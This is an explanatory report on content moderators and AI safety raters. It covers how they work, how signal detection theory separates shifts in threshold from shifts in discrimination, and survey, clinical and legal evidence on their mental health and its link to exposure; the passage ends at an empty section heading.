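# Does prolonged exposure to disturbing content change the judgments of content moderators and AI safety raters?

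## What do moderators and safety raters do, and what would count as a shift in their judgment?

Content moderators review users' posts, images or videos and decide whether they break the rules of the platform that hosts them. Software does much of this checking, and moderators do the rest. Safety raters, whose job is newer, label the inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or acceptable so that its developer can train or test it. Either job can involve looking at killings, sexual abuse, self-harm and hatred for months or years.

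Most research on moderators and safety raters concerns their health, which is a separate question from whether the material changes their decisions. A moderator who has watched a thousand beatings may come to find the next one mild and leave up a video they would once have removed. They might instead start to see threats everywhere and remove too much, or feel worse every month but still apply the rules exactly as before. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how the work is done and how to measure a judgment.

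### A moderator's shift

Moderators mostly work for outsourcing firms, many of them in lower-wage countries, and review items from a queue. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a typical worker who reviews hundreds of items a day and decides each in seconds, relying on memory of complex policies that often change. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, puts the upper end at thousands of decisions a day. A moderator who reviews a thousand items in eight hours without a break has just under 29 seconds for each. Some items need far longer, and *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) quotes an account of moderators who pause, rewind and zoom in to establish what a video shows. It also mentions working days of nine or ten hours.

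A moderator's queue is a poor sample of what people post. On Facebook, it mixes users' complaints with items picked out by software, which moves up whatever looks most severe, is spreading fastest or is most likely to break a rule, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Some queues are narrower. Steiger and colleagues cite a company with one queue for violent and extremist material, such as rapes and beheadings, and another for videos of child abuse. By contrast, violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21% of what users saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about one item in 500, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

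Moderators decide whether each item breaks a rule and, at Meta, mark which policy it violates. Meta gives reviewers in some regions a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations and provides short definitions of certain words. The company trains reviewers when they join and tests them regularly afterwards.

Employers then audit the decisions. Meta re-reviews random samples and compares them with how it expects the policy to be enforced. OSHwiki describes moderators under pressure to meet hourly quotas and agree at a high rate with benchmark or automated decisions, often without knowing how the employer calculates the score. Appeals provide a rougher check. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook users filed about 2.25 million complaints against the removal of ordinary posts, and Meta restored about 786,000 items. People who had reported a post that stayed up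 filed another 1.94 million complaints, and Meta then removed about 190,000 items. Neither number measures how often moderators err, because software made many of the original decisions and restoring a post does not always mean that removing it was a mistake.

### A safety rater's task

A safety rater usually sees a user's request and the AI system's reply, but sometimes sees a whole conversation or two replies to the same request. The rater marks the reply as harmful or acceptable, often adds a category such as self-harm or weapons, and may score the severity. When there are two replies, the rater picks the safer one. Developers use these labels to train the system to avoid replies like those that raters marked as harmful, and to test how often it still produces them. Red-teamers, who try to make a system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault, sometimes rate their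 own results. To check the quality of the ratings, developers commonly slip in items with a known answer, or give the same item to several raters and measure how often they agree.

A large hate speech project illustrates the arrangement, although its raters read tweets rather than AI output. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets using the definition in Twitter's written hateful conduct policy, with three people labeling each tweet. Even with a common definition, they agreed only moderately about tweets at the boundary between hate and non-hate.

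The two jobs overlap because a moderator who removes a post is often also labelling training data. Meta trains and refines its software with the policy labels its moderators assign. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, describes the same practice across social media generally.

### What still reaches people in late 2026

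The share of moderation work that software now does depends on which content is counted. Automated systems removed 81% of the 23.8 million ordinary posts that Meta took down from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. Nearly half of those 23.8 million posts were spam, and software removed over 99% of the spam. Without spam, the automated share falls to about 66%, and it was lower still in categories that depend on meaning and context: 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement.

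Other figures look inconsistent with these. OSHwiki reports that more than 90% of moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram are automated. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Meta's statement to the news site Axios that AI does 50% of its content review. Removals, decisions and reviews are different units, which may explain some of the gap. The reporting itself is also unreliable, so no single percentage deserves much weight. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million records of single moderation actions that eight platforms filed with the EU for the second half of 2025, and compared them with the same platforms' summary reports. Some platforms had used different procedures for the two, which led them to submit inconsistent information.

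Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years AI systems would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta planned for AI to replace more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. That percentage does not translate directly into a share of the staff.

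Staff numbers have nevertheless fallen. Social Media Today reported that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. TikTok is also replacing moderators with AI, as *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November. The Danish centre counted 11 Danish-speaking moderators at TikTok, down from 27 in 2023. OSHwiki cites investigations that found the number of moderators worldwide was still growing, but notes that there are no official statistics and that platforms are reluctant to disclose headcounts.

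Human moderators still handle the cases that software cannot settle and the most serious decisions. At Meta, these include appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It is unclear whether the remaining moderators see less disturbing material than before. Handing repetitive graphic reviews to software should reduce their exposure, but using software to sort content concentrates the harmful items in their queue. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful, or about one in 345. Their best classifiers could not reliably separate hateful tweets from the rest, but about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. A moderator who read only that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22.

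According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the system enforce rules. These reviewers probably also have the most exposure, meaning the amount of disturbing material a person has reviewed. If exposure does change judgments, the decisions Meta uses as its standard could already reflect that change.

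### Judging by a rule and judging by reaction

Raters can judge whether an item meets a written definition (does this post attack people because of their religion?) or report how it strikes them (how offensive do you find this?). Researchers who study data labelling call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Commercial moderation is prescriptive almost by definition, since moderators enforce the company's policy whatever they think of it. Safety rating can be either. Some developers give raters long guidelines, while others leave the standard open because they want to know what ordinary people find harmful.

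Exposure probably affects judgments of how offensive something feels more than it affects decisions made under a rule. When raters judge how offensive something feels, their own reaction is the evidence, so if the reaction weakens, the rating is likely to change too. A moderator applying a rule looks at features of the item instead. A slur stays on the list of slurs even if the moderator no longer reacts to it, and colleagues or auditors can point to the line in the policy that settles the case.

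Written rules only partly protect against a shift in judgment, because they contain words like "graphic", "gratuitous" or "dehumanising", and a person has to decide when those words apply. Software handles many of the clear cases, so moderators see a larger share of the items that the rules help with least. They have only seconds per item, which leaves little time to consult a long policy, and a policy that changes every few weeks is hard to memorise. Under those conditions, a moderator may well rely on a quick impression of how bad the item looks.

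Some researchers go further and treat emotion as part of the skill. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former members of platforms' trust and safety departments and concluded that emotion is an asset in their expertise. Most of the 47 had been managers or directors, and the study relied on their own accounts of their work without testing their decisions. The paper also cites the media philosopher Amit Pinchevski, who argues that moderators are useful to platforms because the material can still hurt them. On that view, a moderator who has gone numb has lost part of their ability to judge content, and written rules can't fully replace it.

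### Measuring a threshold

"Worse judgment" can mean two things, and signal detection theory separates them. Psychologists adapted this mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty from radar engineering in the 1950s. It assumes that every item gives the rater some impression of harmfulness, which can be pictured as a number on a scale. Harmful items produce higher numbers on average, but some harmless items score higher than some harmful ones. The rater flags every item that scores above a cut-off.

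Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a rater tells harmful items from harmless ones, wherever the cut-off lies. It is the distance between the averages of the two groups in units of their standard deviation. The cut-off is the level of severity at which the rater starts to call an item harmful, and the criterion, written c, is its position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The criterion is positive for a rater who needs a lot of convincing and negative for one who flags readily.

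Both follow from two observable rates: the hit rate H, the share of harmful items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless items that the rater flags. If z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which is a simplification.

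An imaginary rater starts the job flagging 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56 (1.28 + 1.28) and a c of 0. A year later, the rater flags only 80% of harmful items. Whether the rater's threshold or discrimination has changed depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items flagged. If that rate has dropped to 5%, d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40, so the threshold has risen and discrimination has hardly changed. If it has risen to 20%, d′ is about 1.68 and c is still 0, so the rater has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones at the same threshold. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful.

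| Rater | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | d′ | c | Correct decisions in 1,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 900 | 50% |
| Higher threshold | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 935 | 64% |
| Weaker discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 800 | 31% |

In both of the later cases the rater misses twice as many harmful items as before, so counting misses does not distinguish them. The usual audit scores can also mislead. The rater with the higher threshold makes more correct decisions than at the start, because most items in this queue are harmless and the drop in wrong flags on them outweighs the extra misses. The share of flags that are correct rises too. Meta publishes a similar figure, "enforcement precision", as a measure of over-enforcement. It averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first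 half of 2026. Precision would probably rise if every moderator became more lenient.

The threshold can also fall. A rater who flags 95% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones has the same d′ of 2.49 and a c of about −0.40. This is the pattern to expect if the work has made a rater quicker to see danger.

A change in a rater's decisions counts as a shift in judgment only if the items are equivalent at both times and the rule is the same. A moderator who removes fewer posts in June than in January may have a cleaner queue or a new policy. Label drift is a systematic change over time in the labels given to equivalent items. To show it, researchers need repeated or matched items and a reference standard for which items are harmful. Specialists set that standard, so if their judgments have shifted in step with the moderators', the audit will show no drift.

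### Feeling, severity and label

Signal detection theory cannot distinguish, from labels alone, between a change in how bad items seem to a rater and a change in the rater's cut-off for flagging them. Suppose that after a year every item, harmful or harmless, seems a little milder to a rater who keeps the old cut-off. Hits and false alarms both fall. If the items instead look as bad as ever but the rater has decided to flag only the worst, perhaps because a supervisor complained about excessive removals, hits and false alarms fall in the same way and c is the same.

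This report therefore distinguishes between how a person feels, how severe an item seems to that person, and which label they give it. Researchers can study feelings through questionnaires, interviews or bodily measures such as heart rate, and perceived severity through ratings on a scale, but they can study labelling only through actual decisions. One of these can change without the others. A moderator may feel nothing at a beheading video but still consider it extremely severe and remove it under the rule, while another may feel sick all day and label every item correctly. If Pinchevski is right, though, numbness should eventually affect the labels, and it is more likely to lower d′ than to raise the threshold, because a numb moderator has lost information about the item.

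Nearly all of the clinical evidence concerns how people feel. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting condition that follows a traumatic event, in which the person relives the event through unwanted memories or flashbacks, avoids reminders of it and stays on alert. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which counts "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events as a qualifying event, including exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures if it is part of a person's work. A moderator who reviews murder videos for a living can therefore meet this part of the definition, but a user who comes across the same video at home does not meet it this way. A diagnosis also requires the symptoms.

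Secondary traumatic stress is a similar set of symptoms in someone who has witnessed or learned about other people's suffering. Shulruff and Menking distinguish it from vicarious trauma, a gradual change in a person's beliefs about safety, trust and control. Of these conditions, vicarious trauma is the most closely related to judgment, because someone who has come to see the world as more dangerous might also see more danger in an ambiguous post.

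Burnout is a response to chronic stress at work that combines exhaustion, cynicism or detachment, and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Quotas and monitoring can produce it even in jobs without disturbing material, such as call centre work, so a finding that burnt-out moderators decide differently would not by itself show that the content caused the difference.

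## How often do moderators become ill or burnt out?

On questionnaires, roughly a quarter to a half of content moderators report enough symptoms to suggest PTSD, depression or serious general distress, and in one African sample more than half did. Only one of the research teams below also did clinical interviews, and it found far less PTSD than the questionnaires had suggested. All of these studies measured health rather than how moderators judged posts.

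### Questionnaires and clinical interviews

The most detailed figures come from Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington. They emailed contractors of a major technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and surveyed 166 moderators. To qualify, respondents needed to have moderated at least six hours a week for at least three months. Their average age was 28, nearly three quarters were men, and they spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two thirds reviewed content involving physical or sexual abuse of children.

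Of the 166 respondents, 43 (25.9%) scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. More than two thirds reported at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches or stomach trouble, and 18.3% drank at a hazardous level. In the previous two weeks, the average respondent had experienced 13 intrusions, meaning unwanted memories or images from work.

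Gauthier and colleagues also report a PTSD rate of 47.8%. This is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 respondents who reported an event that counts as trauma under the diagnostic manual. The other 76 reported none, even though their job included reviewing disturbing material. Some of them may not have thought of their work as trauma when they filled in the form, in which case 25.9% could be too low. But 47.8% is misleading as a rate for moderators in general, because it leaves out everyone who reported no trauma.

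In the Seattle area, the team recruited 19 more moderators and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. The groups were similar in age, education and income. Everyone filled in the same questionnaires and then had standard diagnostic interviews with a trained interviewer. Licensed psychologists reviewed the results. The table shows the share of each group that scored above the cut-off or had the diagnosis.

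| Condition and method | Moderators (19) | Labelers and support workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD, questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Depression, questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Past major depression, interview | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, questionnaire | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 10.5% | 38.5% |
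| Current alcohol use disorder, interview | 5.3% | 15.4% |

Five moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19. The results differ partly because a questionnaire score is a total. Poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating all raise it, even when they come from depression or ordinary stress. A diagnosis requires several kinds of PTSD symptoms together, and these must last more than a month and interfere with daily life. An interviewer can also ask what any nightmares are about and when they started.

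The questionnaire and the interviews probably also counted different traumas. People could report any trauma in their lives on the questionnaire, so a moderator could have met the cutoff because of an assault or a car crash. The interviewers asked specifically about trauma from moderation work. In the comparison group, about two thirds reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire, but the interviewers counted only one person as having one.

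Even a good screening questionnaire produces many false positives when few people have the condition. Suppose that 5% of moderators have PTSD, and that a questionnaire flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 moderators, it would flag 40 of the 50 who have PTSD and 190 of the 950 who don't. That is 23% of all moderators, but only about one in six of those flagged has PTSD. These accuracy figures are invented, but the result is close to what happened in Seattle.

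The result is also imprecise, because one case among 19 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 26%. The interviews therefore don't establish that only one moderator in 20 has PTSD, though they are a good reason not to read questionnaire scores as diagnoses.

### What the comparison group showed

On the questionnaires, the moderators' PTSD and depression scores were not reliably higher than those of the labelers and support workers. In the interviews, however, three moderators had a current mood disorder, while nobody in the comparison group did. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold risk, but with no cases in the comparison group, the ratio depends on a statistical adjustment, so the exact multiple means little. Eleven moderators had had major depression in the past, compared with seven of the others. The team did not assess anyone before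 they started the job, so some of those episodes may predate the moderation work.

The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, at an average of 5.6 out of 80, against 0.04 in the comparison group. The gap is statistically very large (1.5 standard deviations), but much of it comes from the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, and the comparison group had just one such person, so the other 25 seem to have scored zero automatically. The moderators' average was well below a clinical level.

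Hazardous drinking, by contrast, was less common among the moderators (two of 19) than among the labelers and support workers (ten of 26). The interviews found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in drinking or mood disorders, but the interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe. By then, three moderators and none of the others reported problematic cannabis use.

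The drinking result weakens the argument that moderation leads people to drink, but it may reflect the strain of customer support as much as the effects of moderation. Gauthier and colleagues note that support workers deal with frustrated customers every day, often on strict schedules, and may be unusually distressed. The team also collected its data between June 2021 and August 2024, partly during the pandemic, when many of these people were working from home. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

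Gauthier and colleagues cite yearly rates in the general population of 0.2 to 8.4% for PTSD and 2.2 to 10.4% for depression. The moderators look much worse, but the population rates come from diagnostic interviews, so the moderators' interview results are the fairer comparison. One interviewed moderator had PTSD (5.3%), which is within the population range. Three had a current mood disorder (15.8%), which is above the range for depression, but that category covers more conditions and three is a small number of cases.

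### Two surveys of general distress

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, used a broader measure, the CORE-10. Its ten questions cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself over the past week, and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 40. Scores up to 10 count as non-clinical, and scores of 13 or more suggest clinical depression.

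The team recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of those who completed the CORE-10, 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range, 47.6% scored 13 or more, and only 6.9% were in the healthy range. The survey was anonymous and open to anyone who came across it, so the response rate can't be calculated, and people who were suffering had more reason to take part.

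*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced that problem by repeating much of the survey at a single company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. About 80% of its moderators (160 people) took part. Distress was lower, with 24.4% in the moderate-to-severe range and 33.8% scoring 13 or more.

Better sampling may explain some of the drop, but the two groups also differed. The company's moderators were younger, mostly men and mostly in Asia. They had averaged less than two years in the job, compared with more than four in the earlier survey. The most common answer to how often they saw content they found distressing was less than once a month, although half said they saw it at least once a week. The company's trust and safety staff had passed on the survey link, which may have made some moderators cautious about what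 they admitted.

More than half of these moderators had moved from customer support, and half of that group said the move had improved their wellbeing. This fits the Seattle comparison, in which the support workers were not in good health.

Both surveys also included a 17-item scale of secondary and vicarious trauma, which Spence and colleagues wrote for their own study. Neither paper gives a cut-off for it, so the scores cannot show what share of moderators were affected.

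### Moderators in Africa

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of distress. It surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok through outsourcing firms. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the average at Spence and DeMarco's company. About 55% scored above 20, and more than a third scored 25 or higher, which is the severe range. The two earlier surveys probably counted scores of 15 and above as moderate-to-severe, since moderate distress usually starts at 15 on this scale. If so, their percentages include people with lower scores than the 55% does, and the gap between the groups is wider than the percentages suggest.

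Among the African respondents, 27.6% said they were still using drugs or medication to deal with their mental health. On a separate wellbeing questionnaire, 52% scored low enough to suggest depression.

The sample is far from representative of moderators. The researchers, some of whom are former moderators, shared flyers in moderators' online groups, and union groups helped recruit respondents. About 62% of respondents had already left the job. The team approached no current Meta moderators because journalists had recently revealed the secret site where they worked, and the researchers feared that the company might be watching them closely.

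Former moderators scored in the top two bands more often than current ones. Of the 44 current TikTok moderators, 32% did so, compared with 47% of the 34 former TikTok moderators and 78% of the 49 former Meta moderators. The survey included no current Meta moderators. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, they found no clear gap between the platforms.

Abdelkadir and colleagues read the higher distress among former moderators as a sign of lasting trauma. Their survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot separate this explanation from two others. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to quit, and losing the job may have added to their distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on distress than those who had not. One former moderator told the researchers that employers did not regard moderation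 as relevant experience, and that moderation firms had blacklisted him for suing his previous employer.

The current TikTok moderators are the best match for those at Spence and DeMarco's company, because both groups were still in the job. They averaged 17.2, compared with 10.7 at the company, so including former workers explains only part of the difference. Recruitment through activist networks may explain some of the rest. Working conditions probably do too, based on the team's interviews with 15 of the respondents. Some had answered job advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the work was only when training began. Many had moved abroad for it and were living on expired work permits, so they feared the police and couldn't visit home. Non-disclosure agreements stopped them from talking to friends or family about what they had seen.

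### Burnout

None of these teams used a burnout scale. Their questionnaires measure some of the exhaustion but do not properly cover cynicism about the job or the feeling of achieving little, so a distress rate cannot be used as a burnout rate.

Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, call burnout the most widely used measure in research on moderators. But they give no burnout rate for paid moderators, and most of their examples concern volunteers who run online communities, such as Facebook groups and Reddit forums. Volunteers can often choose which cases to take and how much to work, so their burnout rates would be a poor guide to those of paid moderators with hourly quotas.

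A single percentage would also be hard to interpret. The best-known instrument, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, scores each of these three components separately. Its designers intended it for studying how people relate to their workplaces, not for diagnosis. The World Health Organization likewise treats burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Because no clinical threshold separates burnout from tiredness, the rate depends on the cutoff researchers choose.

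Some questions in burnout scales also don't suit the job. For example, some are about whether patients or clients blame the worker for their problems, and moderators have neither. According to a meta-analysis that Gonzalez and Matias cite, only a third of the validation studies of the inventory's general version showed sufficient internal consistency, which is the degree to which answers to questions meant to measure the same thing correlate.

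### Borrowed instruments and missing people

The trauma scales have similar problems. Gonzalez and Matias found only a few recent studies that set out to measure or improve moderators' wellbeing, with little agreement on what to measure, so they turned to related occupations such as social work and nursing. Out of 1,673 articles, they identified 143 that tested whether a questionnaire works in such a job, and chose 12 scales that researchers could adapt for moderators.

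None of the scales was a perfect fit for moderators. The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale was made for clinicians with traumatised clients, and it assumes that workers can choose their cases. The Vicarious Trauma Scale assumes that workers have a real chance to help. It also counts exposure to distressing material as part of the trauma score, so it is poorly suited to testing whether exposure causes trauma. An 84-item scale of beliefs about safety, trust and control comes closer to what moderators describe, but Gonzalez and Matias found validation studies of it only in English.

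They also warn against comparing countries on scales that nobody has validated for that purpose. People in different places may describe the same distress differently. This warning applies to the contrast between the African survey and the others. Researchers have tested a longer version of the CORE-10 in Kenya and the wellbeing questionnaire in Tanzania and South Africa, but the African survey's respondents came from 12 countries.

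General measures of depression and PTSD, like the ones Gauthier and colleagues used, are better supported by research. The larger weakness is that none of the teams assessed moderators before they started the job, so researchers cannot tell how many became ill through the work and how many were already vulnerable when they took it. Employers may not know either, because moderators in Africa told Abdelkadir and colleagues that nobody had checked their mental health when they were hired.

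The other large gap in the evidence is former moderators. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only people who were still moderating, and Spence and DeMarco surveyed a company's current staff. If illness makes people quit, both studies would underestimate the harm. The African survey included former moderators, but it found them through groups whose members may be in worse health than others who left. Fear of stigma also lowers the figures, since moderators may worry that they will lose their jobs if they admit to symptoms.

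No sample was representative of moderators as a whole. Spence and DeMarco came closest to a complete picture of one workplace, but one entertainment company cannot represent all the others. Gauthier and colleagues call for research that follows moderators from their first day until after they leave, which would provide the missing baseline and show what happens to those who drop out.

### Diagnoses and lawsuits

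Lawsuits can establish that particular people are ill, and sometimes that their work made them ill, but they can't show how common illness is, because people who feel well have little reason to sue.

In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a class action by moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement covered thousands of people who had worked for Facebook's contractors in four states. Each was due at least $1,000, whether or not they were ill, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the work had caused the illnesses.

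In December 2024 the Guardian, as quoted by Abdelkadir and colleagues, reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD from exposure to murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism. They had worked in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama and were suing Sama and Meta. According to CNN, 144 of the 185 claimants had volunteered to be assessed.

A clinician's diagnosis is much stronger evidence that a particular person is ill than a questionnaire score is. It is also very unlikely that so many former colleagues would be this ill for unrelated reasons. But these moderators had chosen to sue and then to undergo an assessment that could support their claim, so the proportion diagnosed can't be generalized to everyone who did the job.

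Both companies declined to discuss the claims during the case. Meta told the Guardian that it took the support of moderators seriously, and that its contracts set out what it expected from outsourcing firms, including counselling, training, round-the-clock on-site support and access to private healthcare. Moderators in the African survey said that their employers offered counselling, but that what they told the counsellors reached managers, so some of them stopped going or kept quiet.

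The dispute in Kenya was still going on in late 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in November that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, had called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. A central issue is whether Meta is responsible for the welfare of people it never formally employed. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a claim by 30 former moderators for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each. Their complaint is about more than the content, and one of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who stepped out of line.

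*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman treated for PTSD in Barcelona. She had moderated content for five years, including sexual assaults and child abuse, and had no earlier psychiatric record. She had suffered daily panic attacks for a year, along with nightmares and unwanted images of what she had seen. She avoided her own son and was intensely afraid for his safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. A single case cannot show how often moderators become ill, but this one shows that her symptoms matched the material she had reviewed, a detail the surveys do not provide.

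At least one Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental illness was due to work, according to Spence and DeMarco. The most recent Barcelona case concerns layoffs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) describes a union's attempt in September to overturn the dismissal of 2,062 people at a local subsidiary of Telus, a Canadian firm that had moderated content for Meta. The union calls the layoffs retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights, more than half of whom had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. Telus had attributed the cuts to the end of its contract with Meta. Health surveys rarely reach former moderators, and the layoffs added some 2,000 people to that group.

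## Does more exposure mean more harm?

Moderators who see distressing material every day report more distress than those who rarely see it, but nobody has shown that the harm keeps growing with each extra hour or year. Three surveys linked distress to how often moderators see such material, but the most detailed clinical study found no clear link to how many hours a day they spend on it. All of these studies measured moderators' health and did not test how they judge posts.

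### How often moderators see distressing material

Spence and DeMarco asked their 160 moderators how often they were exposed to distressing content at work. Forty-six said daily, 43 said weekly or monthly, and 71 said less often or never. The table compares these groups, along with those in the earlier online survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Positive numbers mean the more exposed group was worse off. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Both analyses accounted for age, sex, location and time in the job.

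| Comparison | Distress (CORE-10, 0–40) | Secondary and vicarious trauma (17–85) |
|---|---|---|
| One company: daily v weekly or monthly | 4.5 (0.6 to 8.4) | 8.7 (2.5 to 14.9) |
| One company: daily v less often | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) | 8.9 (3.2 to 14.6) |
| Online survey: daily v less than monthly | 3.4 (0.6 to 6.1) | 6.3 (0.7 to 11.8) |
| Online survey: weekly or monthly v less than monthly | 2.1 (−0.6 to 4.9) | 4.3 (−1.3 to 9.8) |
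| Online survey: daily v less than monthly, also adjusted for support and breaks | 1.1 (−1.4 to 3.6) | 1.7 (−3.3 to 6.8) |

At the company, people exposed daily were substantially more distressed than those exposed least, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Even so, about a third of the daily group (16 of 46) had healthy or low distress scores, compared with about two thirds of everyone else.

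Both papers describe a dose-response effect, meaning that harm rises with exposure. In the company's results, however, harm seems to rise mainly in the most exposed group, because the weekly-or-monthly group scored only about 0.2 points higher than the least exposed group on either scale. In the online survey, the middle group scored between the other two, but its difference from the least exposed group could be due to chance.

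Abdelkadir and colleagues measured exposure on a seven-step scale, from rare to many times a day. Each step up was associated with 0.9 more points of distress on the CORE-10. If every step matters equally, respondents at the top of the scale would score 5.4 points higher than those at the bottom. About two thirds of the respondents reported exposure many times a day, so the survey provides only weak evidence about differences among the lower levels.

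None of the three surveys found a link between frequency of exposure and positive wellbeing, which they measured with a separate questionnaire. After a peer reviewer pressed Spence and DeMarco to explain this, they suggested, among other things, that workers in Asia may underreport distress. They also suggested that the wellbeing scale is too general to detect strain from a particular job. The African survey had the same result, which counts against an explanation specific to Asia but is consistent with the scale being too general.

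The last row of the table gives the online survey's result after accounting for three more answers: whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The link between exposure and distress shrank enough that it could be chance. Exposure had explained about 3% of the variation in distress, and these three answers explained another 23%.

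The paper concludes that support at work softens the effect of the content, but the team did not check whether exposure did less harm to well-supported moderators than to others, which is the test this conclusion needs. The companies with the worst queues may also treat their staff worst. Or daily exposure may make people feel guilty about breaks, so that adjusting for guilt removes part of the harm of exposure from the estimate. The paper also notes that trouble switching off from work may be a symptom of distress.

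### Hours a day

Gauthier and colleagues asked moderators how many hours they spent sorting potentially distressing content on a typical day. Among the 166 international moderators, each extra hour was associated with 0.27 more points on the depression questionnaire (95% interval −0.12 to 0.65), where the clinical cut-off is 10. The team analysed PTSD only in the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma, and found a difference of 0.64 points per extra hour (−0.64 to 1.91), with a cut-off of 27.5. In the smaller Seattle sample, the difference was 0.32 points for both conditions, and both intervals included zero. Hours also did not predict either condition three months later.

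Other factors predicted symptoms much better. The strongest was how often people had negative automatic thoughts, such as "I feel like I am up against the world." In the international sample, moderators who scored one standard deviation higher on these thoughts scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on both PTSD and depression. Perceived stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, also went with worse symptoms, although less consistently in the Seattle sample. Moderators who thought their workplace cared little about wellness were more depressed in both samples, but did not have reliably more PTSD symptoms.

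Some of these results are weaker than they look. Thoughts like "I'm a loser" are close to symptoms of depression, so the questionnaires on negative thoughts and depression partly measure the same thing. In Seattle, negative thoughts and avoidant coping predicted both conditions three months later, and stress predicted depression. But those models did not adjust for symptoms at the start, and people who are already depressed are more likely than others to be depressed three months later.

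The team also did not test hours directly against negative thoughts, because it analysed working conditions, personal traits and coping separately. The analysis of working conditions held constant how upsetting people found their intrusions. If long hours cause upsetting intrusions, and those lead to PTSD, this hides part of the harm from long hours.

### Why the surveys disagree

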